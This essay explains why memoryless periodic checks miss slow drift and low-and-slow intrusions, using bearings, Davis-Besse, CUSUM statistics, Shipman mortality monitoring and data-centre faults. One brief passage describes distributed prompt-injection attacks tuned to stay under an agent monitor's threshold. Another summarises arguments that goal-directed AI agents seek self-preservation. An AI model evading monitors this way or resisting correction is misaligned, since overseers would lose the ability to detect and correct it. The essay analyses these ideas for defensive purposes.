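# Slow drift and low-and-slow intrusions: what periodic checks without memory miss

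## Periodic checks, memory and slow threats

Much of the upkeep of machines, computer networks and accounts consists of periodic checks, which are inspections that run on a schedule. They are good at catching sudden failures but much worse at catching slow ones. Suppose a nightly job in a data centre reads the temperature of a bearing in a cooling pump and writes "pass" in a log if the reading is below 80 °C. The bearing normally sits at 55 °C, but it is wearing out and getting a tenth of a degree hotter each day. The job will write "pass" for about 250 nights. The pass at 79.9 °C looks the same in the log as the pass at 55 °C, though anyone who had plotted the readings would have seen them climbing after a month or two.

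The limit of 80 °C is a threshold, the value beyond which a check raises an alarm. The job is a memoryless check, meaning that its result depends only on the current observation and not on earlier inspections. A job that writes a log is still memoryless if no later run reads the log. A standing process, by contrast, keeps running and carries information from one observation to the next. Examples are a program that runs all year with last month's temperatures in its working memory and, for this purpose, a technician who has looked after the same pump for a decade. A nightly job that looks up last month's readings before it decides, and then ends, falls between the two. It uses a stored record, meaning measurements or running totals kept outside the checker where later checks can read them.

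Lowering the limit to 58 °C would send technicians out on false alarms, because readings scatter even on a healthy pump and 58 °C is close to the baseline (the reference for "normal", here 55 °C). Engineers express the size of a change in units of sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the measurement when nothing is wrong. They judge a check by its average run length, the mean number of checks before an alarm, whether true or false. The average run length should be long while the pump is healthy and short once it is not. Raising a single limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Methods such as CUSUM, a running total of deviations from the baseline, improve this tradeoff by carrying a number forward from one check to the next.

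### How often, how well, and what carries over

Complaints about periodic checks often fail to separate how often a check runs, what it can detect, and what it keeps from earlier runs. If the bearing job ran every minute, it would write 1,440 passes a day and raise its alarm at most a day sooner. More frequent checks help catch faults that come and go between checks, which a slowly heating bearing does not do. A sensor that picked up the vibration of a worn bearing could show the wear in one reading, with no history. Sometimes neither frequency nor memory helps. Silent data corruption is a wrong result from faulty hardware that produces no error message, so a check that reads error messages would miss it even if it ran every second and kept every log.

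In March 2002, FirstEnergy, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid of the reactor vessel and found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel, according to a 2004 account by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In places, only about 0.3 inches of stainless steel lining was left. Cooling water had been leaking through a cracked nozzle, one of 69 tubes that pass through the lid. The water contains boric acid, which corrodes carbon steel under some conditions. The operator's own analysis of the causes, *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (FENOC, 2002), concluded that the corrosion had probably gone on for several years before anyone recognised it.

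The plant tracked its coolant loss from unidentified sources. After a repair in 1999, the loss ran at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, within the 1 gallon a minute that the plant's operating rules allowed. But by FENOC's figures, even a tight cooling system has an unexplained loss of about 0.03 gallons a minute, 3,000 times the 0.00001 gallons a minute at which a nozzle leak already matters. Measuring the leak rate every hour would not have revealed such a small leak, and the report calls leak rate "at best a late-term indicator".

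The crust on the lid was a far better record of the leak. The same tiny leak could leave ten cubic inches of boric acid there between one refuelling and the next, and because the deposits accumulate, a single inspection could show the whole period's leakage. Even an inspector who had never seen the plant before could have spotted it if the lid had been clean at the start. But gaskets higher up had leaked in earlier years, and FENOC thought their deposits could have obscured the new ones. The report estimates that if the lid had been clean, and someone had inspected all of it in time, the leak would most probably have been apparent within one or two fuel cycles of the crack going through, before any large-scale corrosion.

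Other signs were meaningful only when compared with earlier ones. The filters in the plant's radiation monitors normally need changing once a month. By June 1999 staff were changing them every two days, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, and that year they had to clean the air coolers in the reactor building nine times, after several years without needing to clean them. Staff did each filter change properly, and the warning was how often the work was needed.

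Davis-Besse is only partly a case of checking without memory, however, because staff had the history and misread it. They noticed the clogging and sent a yellowish-brown substance from the filters to a laboratory, which identified it as the product of a steam environment, but the follow-up did not reach the cause. Among the management issues, FENOC's report lists the need for "collective significance reviews", which look at many small findings together.

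The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a similar problem. GAO found that the NRC's assessments of plants were not adequate for detecting early signs of deteriorating safety, in an industry whose operators write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. GAO proposed a method for spotting such signs, but the NRC objected that getting that close to a plant's operations would mean managing the plant instead of regulating it. GAO replied that it meant analysing data for changes, not telling operators how to run things. A permanent watcher that knows a system well also has influence over it, and people may have good reasons not to want one.

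### Drift and intrusion

Slow threats come in two kinds. One is drift, the gradual movement of a system away from its intended or original state. The bearing and the reactor lid both drifted without anyone intending it. Computer systems also undergo configuration drift, in which their live settings diverge from their declared ones, perhaps through several hurried fixes that each made sense at the time.

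A low-and-slow intrusion is an attack spread over time or over many sources so that no single check detects enough to raise an alarm. *immUNITY* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks inside network hardware, gives several examples. In one, called Slowloris, the attacker opens connections to a web server and sends each request in fragments, just fast enough that the server never closes the connection. In another, one or more machines try different usernames and passwords on the same site. Each flow of traffic contains only a few packets, and the timing or the repetition marks it as an attack. Detecting it can therefore require equipment that keeps some record of earlier traffic.

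Unlike an intruder, drift does not adapt to the threshold. A bearing that keeps wearing will eventually reach 80 °C, and the memoryless check will catch it, though late. An intruder who knows the limit can keep the reading at 79 °C indefinitely. A memoryless check therefore limits how long continuing drift goes undetected, but not an informed intruder's dwell time, the time between a compromise and its detection.

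Research on attacks involving AI agents now assumes opponents of this sort. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) models an attacker who scatters malicious instructions through an agent's session, each too faint to trigger an alarm on its own. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) found that a monitor that carried information across conversations did better than one that judged each conversation alone.

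### Bounded services

Engineers and auditors dealt with these problems long before AI, but the problems now also concern AI systems, which do upkeep, often as short jobs on a timer. *5 ChatGPT and Claude Scheduled Tasks for WordPress.com* (Peduzzi, 2026) offers website owners ready-made prompts for recurring site checks and traffic reports. *Scheduled AI in practice* (Deschryver, 2026) describes a daily AI-written report on an application's health, covering frequent failures, slow requests and notable exceptions. Before that, Deschryver looked at the data when time allowed and the thought occurred. The schedule clearly makes checks more frequent, but findings carry over from one day to the next only if each morning's run reads the earlier reports.

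There is also a theoretical reason to care about short jobs. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that very capable AI need not be an agent with lasting goals of its own. It could instead be "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do bounded tasks and together cover whatever people want done, including developing new services. A bounded task has a defined end and limits on its time, resources and scope. An entry on the forum LessWrong contrasts these services with an AI agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

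Drexler's case for this answers a well-known worry that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2014. An agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to keep existing, protect its goal from change and gather resources, because these make success more likely. Even a modest goal can have this effect. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that one way to play the best possible chess would be to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies to Bostrom that the argument only covers goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system that has to translate one sentence gains nothing from still existing the next day. Any effort it spent on surviving would be wasted, and the ordinary pressure to make such systems efficient would tend to remove it.

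Somebody still has to look after the services, but Drexler argues in Section 19.6 of the report that this doesn't require a standing agent. He lists the jobs that sit above the ordinary ones: consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring service quality, aggregating data across tasks, and upgrading the systems that do the work. He describes these jobs too as "bounded in scope and duration".

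That seems right for each job taken alone. The bearing job, for example, is a monitoring task that ends within seconds. But it doesn't follow that a string of such jobs does everything upkeep requires, and the bearing job is itself a counterexample, because it depends on "aggregating data across tasks". However short the aggregating job is, the data must be stored somewhere between tasks, and Drexler, who calls the passage a brief sketch, does not say where. This omission matters more because the same report elsewhere favours systems that keep no memory from one problem to the next, as a guard against collusion.

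### Goals that end and conditions that do not

Computer scientists who design software agents distinguish achievement goals, which aim to reach some state, from maintenance goals, which aim to keep one (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008, *Goals in Agent Systems*). In temporal logic, where φ stands for a statement such as "the bearing is below 80 °C", an achievement goal is ◇φ (φ is true at some point) and a maintenance goal is □φ (φ is true at every point). *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) makes much the same distinction between transient goals, like charging a battery to 80%, and invariant goals, like never colliding with anything. An agent can set a transient goal aside once it has reached the target, but it has to monitor an invariant goal continuously.

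This seems to be a problem for bounded upkeep, since keeping a pump healthy is a maintenance goal. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) disputes that achievement and maintenance goals are different in kind. Any goal state has to last for some time, if only long enough for someone to detect it, so an achievement goal is a maintenance goal with a short duration. Long maintenance goals can also be split into shorter ones. "The bearing stays below 80 °C all year" is true exactly when the bearing stays below 80 °C on each of the 365 days, so replacing the year-long condition with daily ones doesn't change what we want.

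Periodic checks without memory lose advance warning. In the reactive version of a maintenance goal, the agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write this as □(¬φ → ◇φ), or "whenever φ fails, it later becomes true again". A scheduled check followed by a repair fits this formula well. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of a robot that goes to refuel when its tank drops below a set level. This policy works well for fuel because a low tank is easy to fix, but it is a bad policy for a reactor lid. A reactor lid needs the proactive version, in which the agent avoids situations that will lead to a violation. To do that, the agent needs a forecast, and a forecast needs a rate of change, which a single thermometer reading doesn't give.

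Splitting also fails when a condition depends on what happens over a period of time. Suppose a company wants no more than 5 gigabytes of customer data to leave its network in any month, and a daily check raises an alarm at 500 megabytes. An intruder who takes 200 megabytes a day stays below the daily threshold, so every check gives the correct result, but after thirty days the intruder has taken 6 gigabytes.

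A standing agent that watched the pump and the network all year would have both the rate and the monthly total. A nightly job that ran for ten seconds would have them too, if it saved one number to a file for the next night's job to read. It is therefore an open question how much people lose when they split upkeep into separate checks, and whether they need a standing agent to recover it or only the file.

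## Why a single threshold is slow to notice a small change

Statisticians who monitor factory production worked out decades ago how much a check loses by ignoring earlier readings. Their standard check without memory is the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single reading lies more than 3σ above or below the baseline. If the readings of the healthy pump bearing scatter around 55 °C with a σ of 2 °C, the alarm goes off below 49 °C or above 61 °C.

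Suppose the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Then a reading from a healthy bearing falls outside the limits with probability p = 0.0027. The average run length, A, is the average number of checks up to and including the first alarm. The first check adds one to the count. With probability p it raises an alarm and the count ends. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p, the next check begins where the first one did, with A checks still to come on average. So A = 1 + (1 − p)A, which gives A = 1/p, or about 370 checks. With one check a night, that is about one false alarm a year. The argument works only for a check without memory, because if a run of high readings made the next alarm more likely, the average wait after a pass would no longer be A.

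If the bearing's average temperature rises by 1σ, to 57 °C, and stays there, the upper limit is only 2σ away, so p rises to 0.023 and the average wait falls to 44 nights. About one such shift in ten would still be unnoticed after 100 nights. A shift of 0.5σ takes 155 nights to notice on average, or about five months. A shift of 3σ puts the average on the limit, so half of the readings raise an alarm and the average wait is two nights.

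An upper limit of 58 °C would detect the rise to 57 °C in about three nights, but the healthy bearing would set off a false alarm every 15 nights.

### Carrying one number forward

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, gets around part of this tradeoff. Let y be the distance of a reading above the baseline in units of σ, so that 57 °C gives y = 1. The checker keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and updates it with each reading:

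S = max(0, S + y − k)

The alarm goes off when S passes a limit h. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary scatter, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to catch, so k = 0.5 for a shift of 1σ. A second total, with the sign of y reversed, detects falls.

Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Statistical Process Control* that a plain sum of the deviations wanders further and further from zero even when nothing is wrong. Subtracting k keeps pulling S back down. The max stops S at zero, so a long healthy spell can't push it far below zero and delay detection of a later fault. After a 1σ shift, y averages 1, so S gains about half a unit a night and takes roughly ten nights to pass a limit of 5.

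Lawson works through an example in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, using fifteen simulated readings with a baseline of 50 and a σ of 5. The first seven come from a healthy process. The average then rises by about 1.3σ, to 56.5, and stays there. All fifteen readings fall between the 3σ limits of 35 and 65, and the highest, 60.7, is the fourth, from the healthy stretch. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the total for rises is as follows.

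| Reading | Value | y | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The high fourth reading raises S to 2.13, but S falls again over the ordinary readings that follow. After the shift, every reading is high, though none is remarkable on its own, and S passes 5 on the twelfth reading, the fifth since the change.

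A single total is a poor guide to when the change began, though. Bourazas gives the usual estimate, that the shift began just after S was last at zero. Here that would be the second reading, six readings too early, because S happened not to return to zero before the real shift. An engineer who wanted to know what happened when the shift began would need the readings themselves.

The other common method is the exponentially weighted average. The checker keeps a running average z and updates it with each reading x:

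z = λx + (1 − λ)z

With λ = 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. The alarm goes off when z moves too far from the baseline. Averaging reduces the scatter, so the limits for z can be much closer than 3σ. On Lawson's readings, z reaches 55.1 on the tenth reading and crosses its limit two readings before CUSUM alarms. This lead is due to chance, since the two methods are about equally fast on average. Setting λ to 1 gives all the weight to the newest reading, which makes the method a Shewhart chart.

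Both methods carry forward one number per total or average, however long they run. Jayakumar and Dey (2026), in *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection*, chose CUSUM for the small computers that monitor wireless sensors in factories partly because it needs little storage.

In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, for a sudden shift of known size, a CUSUM with k set to half the shift has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same average run length between false alarms. This is true even when the other methods keep every past reading instead of only S. The proof assumes independent readings and a known baseline, and real measurements often violate both assumptions.

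### How much the memory gains

Lawson compares the methods at several sizes of shift. With one check a day, the average run lengths are waits in days.

| Lasting shift | Single 3σ threshold | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Weighted average (λ = 0.2) | Weighted average (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
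| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 4σ | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5σ | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

For a shift of 0.5σ or 1σ, CUSUM is about four times as fast as the single threshold and raises fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower for shifts of 3σ or more, because a total at zero can pass 5 in one step only if a reading lies more than 5.5σ above the baseline, while the single threshold needs just 3σ. Engineers therefore often run both charts at once. The weighted average with λ = 0.4 is a reasonable compromise. It has the same false-alarm run length as the single threshold, matches its speed at 3σ, and is more than three times as fast at 1σ.

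Bourazas points out that a Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0. Since k should be half the shift, the 3σ chart is the best possible detector for a 6σ shift. A single threshold is therefore very good at detecting big, sudden failures, but people often use it for other things.

"Runs rules", which factory inspectors have long used, are a simpler way to add memory. They also raise an alarm when, say, four of the last five readings lie more than 1σ from the baseline on the same side. On Lawson's data this rule would alarm on the eleventh reading, one before CUSUM. *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*, Knoth's help page for statistical software, lists exact average run lengths (ARLs) that Champ and Woodall published in 1987. Adding the four-of-five rule to a 3σ chart cuts the average wait to detect a 1σ shift from 44 checks to 13. But it also cuts the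 average run between false alarms from 370 checks to 166, so the speed comes partly from alarming more often. CUSUM detects the same shift in 10 checks on average and raises a false alarm every 465.

A checker without memory can also detect small shifts sooner by taking more readings at each check. Averaging five readings shrinks the scatter by a factor of √5, and Lawson finds that a 3σ chart of such averages catches a 1σ shift in about 4.5 checks. With one check a day, that is faster than CUSUM on one reading a day, but it takes about 22 readings, against 10 for CUSUM. Averaging also reduces only the scatter that differs between the five readings. If the pump runs hot all day because the weather is warm, all five will be high.

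More elaborate memory doesn't seem to help much. Some researchers have proposed taking a weighted average of the weighted average, or even a third average of that. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) compared these methods with a single weighted average and concluded that they "are not worth the required effort". The single average was quicker to detect a change that came some time after monitoring had started, which is the usual case.

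The gain from memory also depends on how many checks there are. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) examined short production runs, in which a machine makes one product for a limited number of inspections. For increases of 1% to 5% in the monitored ratio, a weighted average cut detection time by roughly 15–40% compared with a Shewhart-type chart, at least when both quantities in the ratio varied about equally and by a fair amount. For increases of 10% or more, the two methods were equivalent. These gains are much smaller than the fourfold gain in Lawson's table, which assumes that monitoring can go on indefinitely.

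### A bias that stays small and a drift that grows

All of these figures concern a shift that happens once and stays the same size. If the shift is small enough, a single threshold hardly responds to it. In Champ and Woodall's figures, a lasting shift of 0.2σ reduces the average run length of a 3σ chart from 370 to 308. The eventual alarm is little evidence of a shift, because a healthy machine would have raised one almost as soon. If the limit is further out, as with the bearing job's 80 °C, a small constant bias will in practice never raise an alarm, and an informed intruder relies on this.

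A drift that keeps growing eventually reaches any fixed threshold, but it can grow large first. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* lists F. F. Gan's 1992 results for a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules under drift* lists results that Aerne, Champ and Rigdon published in 1991 for a single threshold at 3.07σ. If the average climbs by 0.01σ per check, the single threshold takes 96 checks to detect the drift, which has reached about 1σ by then. CUSUM takes 52 checks, when the drift is about 0.5σ. At 0.1σ per check the gap narrows to 19 checks for the single threshold and 15 for CUSUM. At 1σ per check the single threshold is faster, taking 3.4 checks compared with 5.2 for CUSUM.

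The two charts in this comparison have different false-alarm rates, which could make CUSUM look better than it is. But the first of these help pages also gives figures for a stricter CUSUM, which raises a false alarm only about once in 1,730 checks and still takes just 57 checks to detect the drift at 0.01σ. So memory roughly halves the delay for a very slow drift, a smaller gain than the fourfold one for a small constant shift.

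If σ is 2 °C, the bearing's drift of 0.1 °C a day is 0.05σ a day. A memoryless check would catch it in about 250 days with the limit at 80 °C, but in about a month with the limit near 61 °C. Gan's CUSUM would take 21 days. Most of the eight-month delay therefore came from setting the limit 12.5σ from the baseline, and only a small part from the lack of memory. The threshold is probably the first thing to examine when improving a periodic check.

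CUSUM is also not the best possible method for detecting a drift, since Moustakides's proof concerns a sudden shift. Zou, Liu and Wang (2009) compared five methods in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts*. They found that when false alarms have to be very rare, a method that tests the readings for a straight-line trend performs best overall. This test needs the past readings and cannot run on S alone.

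### What a log of passes leaves out

Many scheduled checks store only "pass" or "fail" and discard the reading, so their logs are slow to reveal a small shift. After a 1σ shift, the failure rate of a 3σ check rises from 0.27% to 2.3%, but failures are still so rare that the log barely changes. A month of nightly checks has a 50% chance of containing no failures on the shifted bearing, compared with 92% on a healthy one. A month without failures is therefore only weak evidence that the bearing is healthy.

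Thirty stored temperatures would be enough to detect the shift. The average of 30 independent readings has a standard deviation of only σ/√30, or 0.18σ, and a shift of 1σ is more than five times that.

A cumulative method can also run on pass/fail verdicts. Bourazas gives a version of CUSUM for counts, which for failure rates of 0.27% and 2.3% amounts to adding nearly 1 to S for each failure and subtracting about 0.0094 for each pass. If h is just under 1, the first failure raises an alarm, so the method is the same as the Shewhart chart. With h slightly higher, an alarm takes two failures within 105 nights. This rule gives a false alarm about once every 1,870 nights, but it takes 92 nights on average to catch the 1σ shift. A CUSUM on the temperatures with the same false alarm rate takes about 13.

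The loss is so large because the threshold is far from the baseline, so almost every reading passes. If the job instead recorded whether each reading was more than 0.5σ above the baseline, a healthy bearing would exceed that limit on 31% of nights and the shifted one on 69%, a difference that a few weeks of records would reveal. But that limit would be useless as an alarm, because a healthy machine would set it off about every third night. A job that both calls out technicians and keeps records for detecting small shifts therefore needs to store something other than its alarm verdict.

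### False alarms across many measurements

A run length of 465 checks between false alarms may be acceptable for one bearing, but a large site may check 1,000 quantities every day. At that rate it would get about two false alarms a day, or nearly 800 a year. Somebody has to look into each of them, which leaves less attention for real faults.

The remedy is a higher limit. To get one false alarm a month from all 1,000 quantities combined, each needs a false-alarm run length of 30,000 checks. Bourazas gives David Siegmund's approximation for the run length of a CUSUM, from which the required h is about 9.1. The wait for a 1σ shift then rises from 10 days to about 19. A single threshold would have to move from 3σ to 4.15σ, and its wait for the same shift would rise from 44 days to more than 1,200. Memory therefore helps much more when there are many quantities to watch, with CUSUM's speed advantage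 over a single threshold rising from four times for one quantity to more than sixty times for a thousand.

These calculations assume independent readings, but real readings often resemble the ones just before them. Bourazas gives an example in which half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next, and a CUSUM that should have a false alarm every 200 checks has one every 38. The usual remedy is to model how each reading depends on the previous one and run the CUSUM on what the model doesn't explain.

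The baseline and σ are also estimates. If the estimated σ is too small, the limits are too tight and false alarms become more frequent. Lawson simulates a weighted average whose baseline comes from 100 readings. To be 90% sure of at least 465 checks between false alarms, the limits have to be about 15% wider than with a known σ. The wider limits slow detection only slightly.

Health regulators have faced the problem on a much larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2011) discusses how to monitor more than 200,000 indicators of excess deaths at once. If each indicator gave a false alarm once every 465 checks on average, 200,000 indicators would produce about 430 false alarms per round.

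### Harold Shipman's patients

Interest in monitoring deaths this way grew in Britain after the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients over more than two decades. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, most of them older women. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes the 65th victim, an 81-year-old who had a bad chest in the cold January of 1986. Shipman was due to visit her at home, and a relative saw her through the window, dead on the sofa. Such a death looks ordinary on its own, and the evidence was in the number of deaths.

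Deaths are counts, so the CUSUM adds each year's observed deaths to a running total, S, and subtracts an allowance. For a doctor expected to have ten patient deaths a year, the formula in Bourazas's notes gives an allowance of 14.4 for detecting a doubling, so S grows only in years with more than 14 deaths. A risk-adjusted version changes the expected number to fit the patients, since a doctor with many old patients will have more deaths.

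Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a closely related method to the deaths of Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. Depending on the data source and the comparison group, it could have raised an alarm in 1985, thirteen years before his arrest, or in 1997, one year before. Even the 1985 alarm would have come after more than 60 murders.

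Spiegelhalter and Best stress that the 1985 alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors. The inquiry asked researchers at Imperial College London whether monitoring these rates was feasible. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best, Bottle and colleagues (2003) collected annual deaths for 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. Even after adjustment for age, death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, and the data contained little about how ill the patients were. The team therefore widened the allowance for chance variation, and chose alarm thresholds that accounted for the number of doctors.

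A threshold designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. The researchers estimated that it would catch 97% of doctors with such an increase, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A threshold designed for an increase of four standard deviations flagged 12, including Shipman. The researchers thought that poor data and patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explained most of the other alarms.

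*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined five of the 11 other doctors, all of whom worked in West Sussex. Death rates among their patients were still 45% to 139% above the county average after adjustment for age and sex. But more than a third of the deaths had happened in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally, and the doctors with the largest share of such deaths had the highest death rates. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. In 39 cases the notes contained too little information for either reviewer to be sure about signing the death certificate. The investigators looked at only one year for each doctor and called the work time-consuming and costly.

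England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors at the time. At the rates in the pilot, the stricter threshold would flag about 300 innocent doctors over seven years, and the looser one more than 850. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommended such charts as a screening tool, with a cautious, staged investigation after each signal. It is debatable whether this is worthwhile for catching murderers, who are very rare, but it looks more useful for finding bad care.

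Since 2007 a group at Imperial College has run CUSUM charts every month on deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every general acute NHS hospital trust in England. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, an early alert was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care. The group assesses each alert before writing to the hospital.

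## Faults that hide between inspections, or from every inspection

A CUSUM adds up readings, so it can only detect a fault that affects a reading somebody takes. Some faults appear and do their damage between two inspections, and others are present at every inspection without changing the reading.

### Choosing the interval

Maintenance engineers study inspection intervals with the delay-time model, which Christer proposed in 1976 for building maintenance and later extended to industrial machinery. As Wang explains in *Delay Time Modelling*, the model divides the path to failure into two stages. In the first, the machine works normally and there is nothing to find. The second begins when a defect becomes detectable by inspection, perhaps through noise, heat or staining, and ends when the machine fails. The length of this second stage is called the delay time, or warning period, and an inspection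 during it can prevent the failure.

The warning period depends on who is looking as well as on the machine. Wang gives the example of a car exhaust whose support bracket is rusting through. The driver, who doesn't normally look under the car, gets almost no warning before the exhaust collapses, but a mechanic who looked might have had weeks or months.

Suppose that inspections happen every T days, that each one finds every defect present, and that repairs follow at once. Defects appear at a constant average rate of λ per day, so a new one is equally likely to appear at any moment between two inspections. Let F(t) be the probability that a warning period is shorter than t days. A defect that appears with t days to go until the next inspection will cause a failure first with probability F(t). Adding this up over the whole interval gives Wang's formula for the expected number of failures between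 inspections, λ∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt. The expected number of defects is λT, so dividing one by the other gives

share of defects that fail before the next inspection = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt

If the warning period follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, then F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/30), and the share is 1 − (30/T)(1 − e^(−T/30)). This is 1/e, or about 37%, with monthly inspections, about 11% with weekly ones, and 1.6% with daily ones. When the interval T is short, the share is close to T/60, so halving the interval roughly halves the failures.

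Monthly inspections miss many defects even when the average warning is a month long, because many warnings in an exponential distribution are short. About a fifth of defects cause a failure within a week of becoming visible. If every defect gave exactly 30 days' warning, monthly inspections would catch them all. Wang contrasts the model with the "potential failure interval" used in another approach to maintenance planning, which treats the warning period as a constant. An engineer who knows only the average warning therefore doesn't know enough to set the inspection interval.

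Inspections also often require stopping the machine. Suppose an inspection takes half an hour, a failure puts the machine out of action for a day, and a defect appears every 60 days on average. Daily inspections would then result in about 30 minutes of downtime a day, nearly all of it for the inspections themselves. Monthly inspections would reduce the average to about 10 minutes a day, mostly from failures. Downtime is lowest, at six to seven minutes a day, when the machine is inspected every nine or ten days.

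This calculation leaves out memory because an inspector who finds every defect that is present doesn't need last week's results. The remaining failures happen because nobody inspected in time.

### Random misses and repeated ones

Real inspections also miss defects. Wang reports that almost none of the case studies using the model supported the assumption of perfect inspection. The usual correction assumes that each inspection finds a defect with probability r, regardless of what earlier inspections found, so a defect missed at one inspection has the same chance of being found at the next.

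An inspection may instead miss the same defect every time, because it measures the wrong thing or measures under the wrong conditions. Suppose an inspection finds 30% of the defects present. Each defect could have a 30% chance of being found each time, or the inspection could always find the same 30% and never the other 70%. With the same exponentially distributed warning period averaging 30 days, the share of defects that end in failure is as follows.

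| Interval | Finds every defect | Finds each defect with a 30% chance each time | Always finds 30% of defects, never the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 37% | 74% | 81% |
| Weekly | 11% | 40% | 73% |
| Daily | 1.6% | 9% | 70% |

A daily inspection that randomly misses 70% of defects does slightly better than a perfect weekly one. But if it misses the same defects every time, inspecting daily is barely better than inspecting monthly. A record of past results wouldn't help find those defects either, because it would contain only passes for them.

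A single trial of the inspection on a set of known defects would find 30% of them in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an engineer has to inspect the same defects again. If the second inspection finds 30% of the defects the first one missed, the misses are random, and if it finds none, they are not.

*Imperfect inspection of a system with unrevealed failure* (Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade, 2019) applies the delay-time model to equipment that stands idle until an emergency, such as fire alarms, isolation valves and the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods. A failure in such equipment goes unnoticed until a test or a real emergency, and even a test may miss it, since arguably no test can reproduce the exact conditions of an emergency. The paper's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where regular tests would have found the backup power systems working, but no power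 was available when the flood came.

Their formulas nevertheless assume that each miss is independent of the last. If a test passes a failed system with probability β, the formulas give the chance of two passes in a row as β². But if a failed flood barrier passes because the test never applies the load of a real flood, it will pass next month for the same reason, so the chance of two passes is close to β. They find that replacing the equipment at a fixed age, whatever the tests show, makes up for poor inspection. That would still work here, because it doesn't depend on finding the defect.

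### Processors that compute wrong answers

The best measurements of faults that inspections repeatedly miss come from large data centres, where some processors silently corrupt data. Meta began investigating such processors in 2018, and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company had found hundreds of them. One calculated 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156.24, which caused rows to go missing from a database. The errors Meta found come from flaws in particular chips and recur on the same machines. They affect about one device in a thousand, compared with about one in a million for the random errors that cosmic rays cause in healthy chips.

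*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) compares two tools that Meta built to find these chips. Fleetscanner runs tests during maintenance, when engineers have already moved the live work off a machine, and the tests last about a minute on average. Ripple runs all the time on machines doing live work, in bursts averaging about 40 milliseconds. The comparison uses about three years of data on one family of processor defects.

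| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 68 million over its lifetime | 2.5 billion a month |
| Testing time, all machines | 4 billion seconds over its lifetime | 100 million seconds a month |
| Share of the detected defects that it finds | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool finds | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both find | about 6 months | about 15 days |

For the 70% of defects that both tools can find, Ripple's advantage is that it tests more often. Fleetscanner tests machines only during maintenance, and takes five or six months to cover nearly all of them. A chip that went bad at a random moment in such a cycle would corrupt data for about three months on average before its next test, compared with about a week in a 15-day cycle.

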